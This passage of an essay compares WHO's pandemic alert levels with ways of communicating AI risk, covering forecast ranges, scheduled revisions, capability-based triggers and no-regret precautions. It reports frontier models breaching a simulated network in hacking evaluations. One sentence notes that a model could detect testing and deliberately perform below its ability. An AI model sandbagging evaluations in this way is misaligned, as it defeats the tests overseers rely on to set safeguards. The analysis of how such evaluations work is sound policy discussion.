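Joint purchasing gives small countries more bargaining power over price and liability, the terms Ewa Kopacz had rejected for Poland. In 2011, ECDC's *WHO's Final Report on the functioning of the International Health Regulations* noted that the European Commission was developing a joint system with interested countries. But a large buyer can order too much. In May 2021 the Commission ordered 900 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, two for every resident of the EU, on top of earlier orders and with an option on 900 million more. Demand later fell, and Europe again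 had more vaccine on order than people wanted. Poland refused further deliveries, and Pfizer sued. In 2023 the Commission renegotiated the contract to reduce and delay deliveries.

### The pandemic emergency

In 2024 WHO's member countries amended the IHR to add the pandemic emergency, a level above the international health emergency. The amendments took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025. The new level differs from phase 6 mainly in the conditions for declaring it.

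| | Phase 6 in 2009 | Pandemic emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases covered | Influenza | Any communicable disease |
| Spread | Sustained outbreaks in two WHO regions | Wide spread to and within several countries, or a high risk of it |
| Health systems | No condition | Unable to cope, or at high risk of this |
| Society and economy | No condition | Substantial disruption, or a high risk of it |
| Response | No condition | Needs rapid, coordinated international action across government and society |
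| Source of the rule | WHO's planning guidance | The IHR, which are binding |

A virus that spread everywhere but did not overwhelm hospitals would not qualify for the new level. By the winter of 2009–10, H1N1 probably would not have qualified in most countries. But in June 2009, when young patients were dying in Mexican hospitals, officials could reasonably have seen a high risk that it would overwhelm health systems. So the new level could still produce a false alarm, but WHO would have to explain why it expected serious harm, and people could check that reasoning later.

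The new rule partly avoids the difficulty of estimating severity early, which was why the review panel had wanted to keep severity out of the definition of a pandemic. The rule requires only a high risk, and WHO can declare an ordinary international health emergency while it waits for better data. WHO's draft surveillance guidance would also have countries report PISA ratings during an influenza pandemic emergency, which would connect the alarm to a measure of severity. However, the countries rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", so WHO still has no intermediate level like the one the Emergency Committee asked for in January 2020.

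WHO first had to consider the new level in May 2026, for the Ebola epidemic in Congo and Uganda. On 17 May, when Congo had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, Tedros declared an international health emergency but ruled out a pandemic emergency. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee met on 19 May. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that it met again on 18 August, and that Tedros agreed with its advice that the epidemic still did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. This was a sensible use of the two levels, since Ebola threatened the region far more than the rest of the world. But the epidemic went on to kill thousands of people, which shows that an alarm at the lower level can still mean a disaster. Distant governments may nevertheless take the lower level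 as a reason to do less.

The main dispute has been about WHO's authority. The United States formally rejected the amendments in July 2025 (Aboulenein, 2025). American officials argued that WHO could use them to order lockdowns and travel restrictions. Tedros replied that the decision rested on "inaccuracies" (Cullinan, 2025, *WHO's Tedros*). MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) described the amendments as giving WHO the authority to declare a pandemic emergency, while South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, said they give it no new powers. Both descriptions are defensible, because WHO can use a new label but still cannot force a country to do anything. The American objection came from anger over COVID-19, and better criteria for an alarm are unlikely to persuade a government that distrusts the organisation raising it. The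 World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member countries, is due to review how the amended rules are working in 2027.

### Ranges instead of dates

People who warn about AI could give probabilities for several dates, for example a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, 50% by 2031 and 80% by 2045. If AGI did not arrive by the end of 2027, that would be what the forecaster had expected. Critics can fairly reply that hardly any outcome would prove such a forecast wrong, so forecasters could also publish many short-term forecasts. If 20 independent events each had a 30% chance of happening, as forecast, the chance that none happened would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Events in AI may not be independent, because a single slowdown could delay them all. Even so, such a record would help to distinguish an unlucky forecaster from an alarmist long before 2045.

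A hedged warning is easy to ignore or misreport, as happened with WHO's forecast of a moderate pandemic and with the later medians behind "AI 2027". In the road-salting experiment, people made better decisions when they saw a probability with advice. An AI warning could likewise begin with advice, such as testing systems before release, and then give the probability that justifies it.

### Revisions in public

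Forecasters could also revise their estimates on a fixed schedule and keep the old versions available. The AI Futures Project already updates its forecasts several times a year, but when it moved its predicted dates later, newspapers treated the change as a retreat.

Even a perfect forecaster's median date will shift as time passes. The forecaster in the earlier example gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 and had a median in the middle of 2029. If 2026 ends without AGI, 90% of the original probability remains. Half of that is 45%, the amount assigned to 2027, 2028 and 2029 together, so the median moves to the end of 2029. The forecast has slipped by six months, although the forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive in 2026.

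A series of small delays looks like bluffing to someone who doesn't know this. Forecasters could reduce the misunderstanding by announcing in advance how far a quiet year would move their predicted dates. They would also have to be willing to report good news. Campaigners may resist this, as WHO resisted standing down, because it seems to concede the argument to their critics.

### Triggers based on what AI can do

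A developer can avoid predicting dates by deciding in advance which test results will require which precautions. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version defined two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. For hacking, a model would reach Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

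By December 2026 OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that its own tests supported the rating. With safeguards off and nobody defending the network, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A test result like this is a much firmer basis for a warning than a predicted date, because outsiders can repeat the test.

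The same tests show how a trigger can come too late. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into that network, so anyone waiting for a first success would have had almost no time to prepare. A trigger has to be early even when progress is steady. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and safeguards take a year to build. The ability will double three times during that year, so the developer has to set the trigger at an eighth of the dangerous level. A trigger set that low will sometimes lead to precautions against a danger that never arrives, as a cautious hospital alarm does.

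WHO's phase 6 was also a trigger based on measurement. It worked as designed, but it measured the virus's spread when governments were preparing for deaths. AI tests could also measure the wrong thing, or a model could detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform below its ability. AI companies also set most of their triggers themselves. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Independent testers and legal requirements would make triggers harder to relax, but also slower to correct if badly chosen.

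### Preparations that are useful anyway

Some precautions pay for part of their cost even if AGI comes late. Better network security stops human criminals, and a duty to report serious AI incidents helps engineers fix ordinary faults. If *B* is this everyday benefit, the rule for buying vaccine becomes

*p* × *L* > *C* − *B*.

Suppose a measure costs €10 million, brings €8 million in everyday benefits and would prevent a €1 billion loss if the danger is real. The everyday benefits lower the probability of danger needed to justify the measure from 1% to 0.2%. If they exceed the cost, the measure is worthwhile whatever anyone thinks about AGI, and a wrong forecast can't discredit it.

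The review panel applied similar reasoning to influenza. It urged countries to vaccinate high-risk people every year, partly to gain practice in delivering vaccine and to encourage companies to build more factories. PISA is also useful every winter.

But measures that are easy to defend after a false alarm may be too small for a real emergency. The panel proposed a fund of at least $100 million so that WHO could respond quickly, and member countries created one in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic. France alone spent €2.8 billion on masks in the first months of COVID-19. Likewise, better network security would make it harder for an AI system to break into other computers but would not make a superintelligent system safe.

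A government can reduce this problem by planning in advance how to expand a small measure. Legislators could let a regulator halt the most dangerous AI development only after independent tests reach a stated level, and require a new vote to continue the halt. In a decade when no test reached that level, this would cost little more than the testers' salaries. France's experience with masks suggests that even this small expense needs someone to defend it every year.
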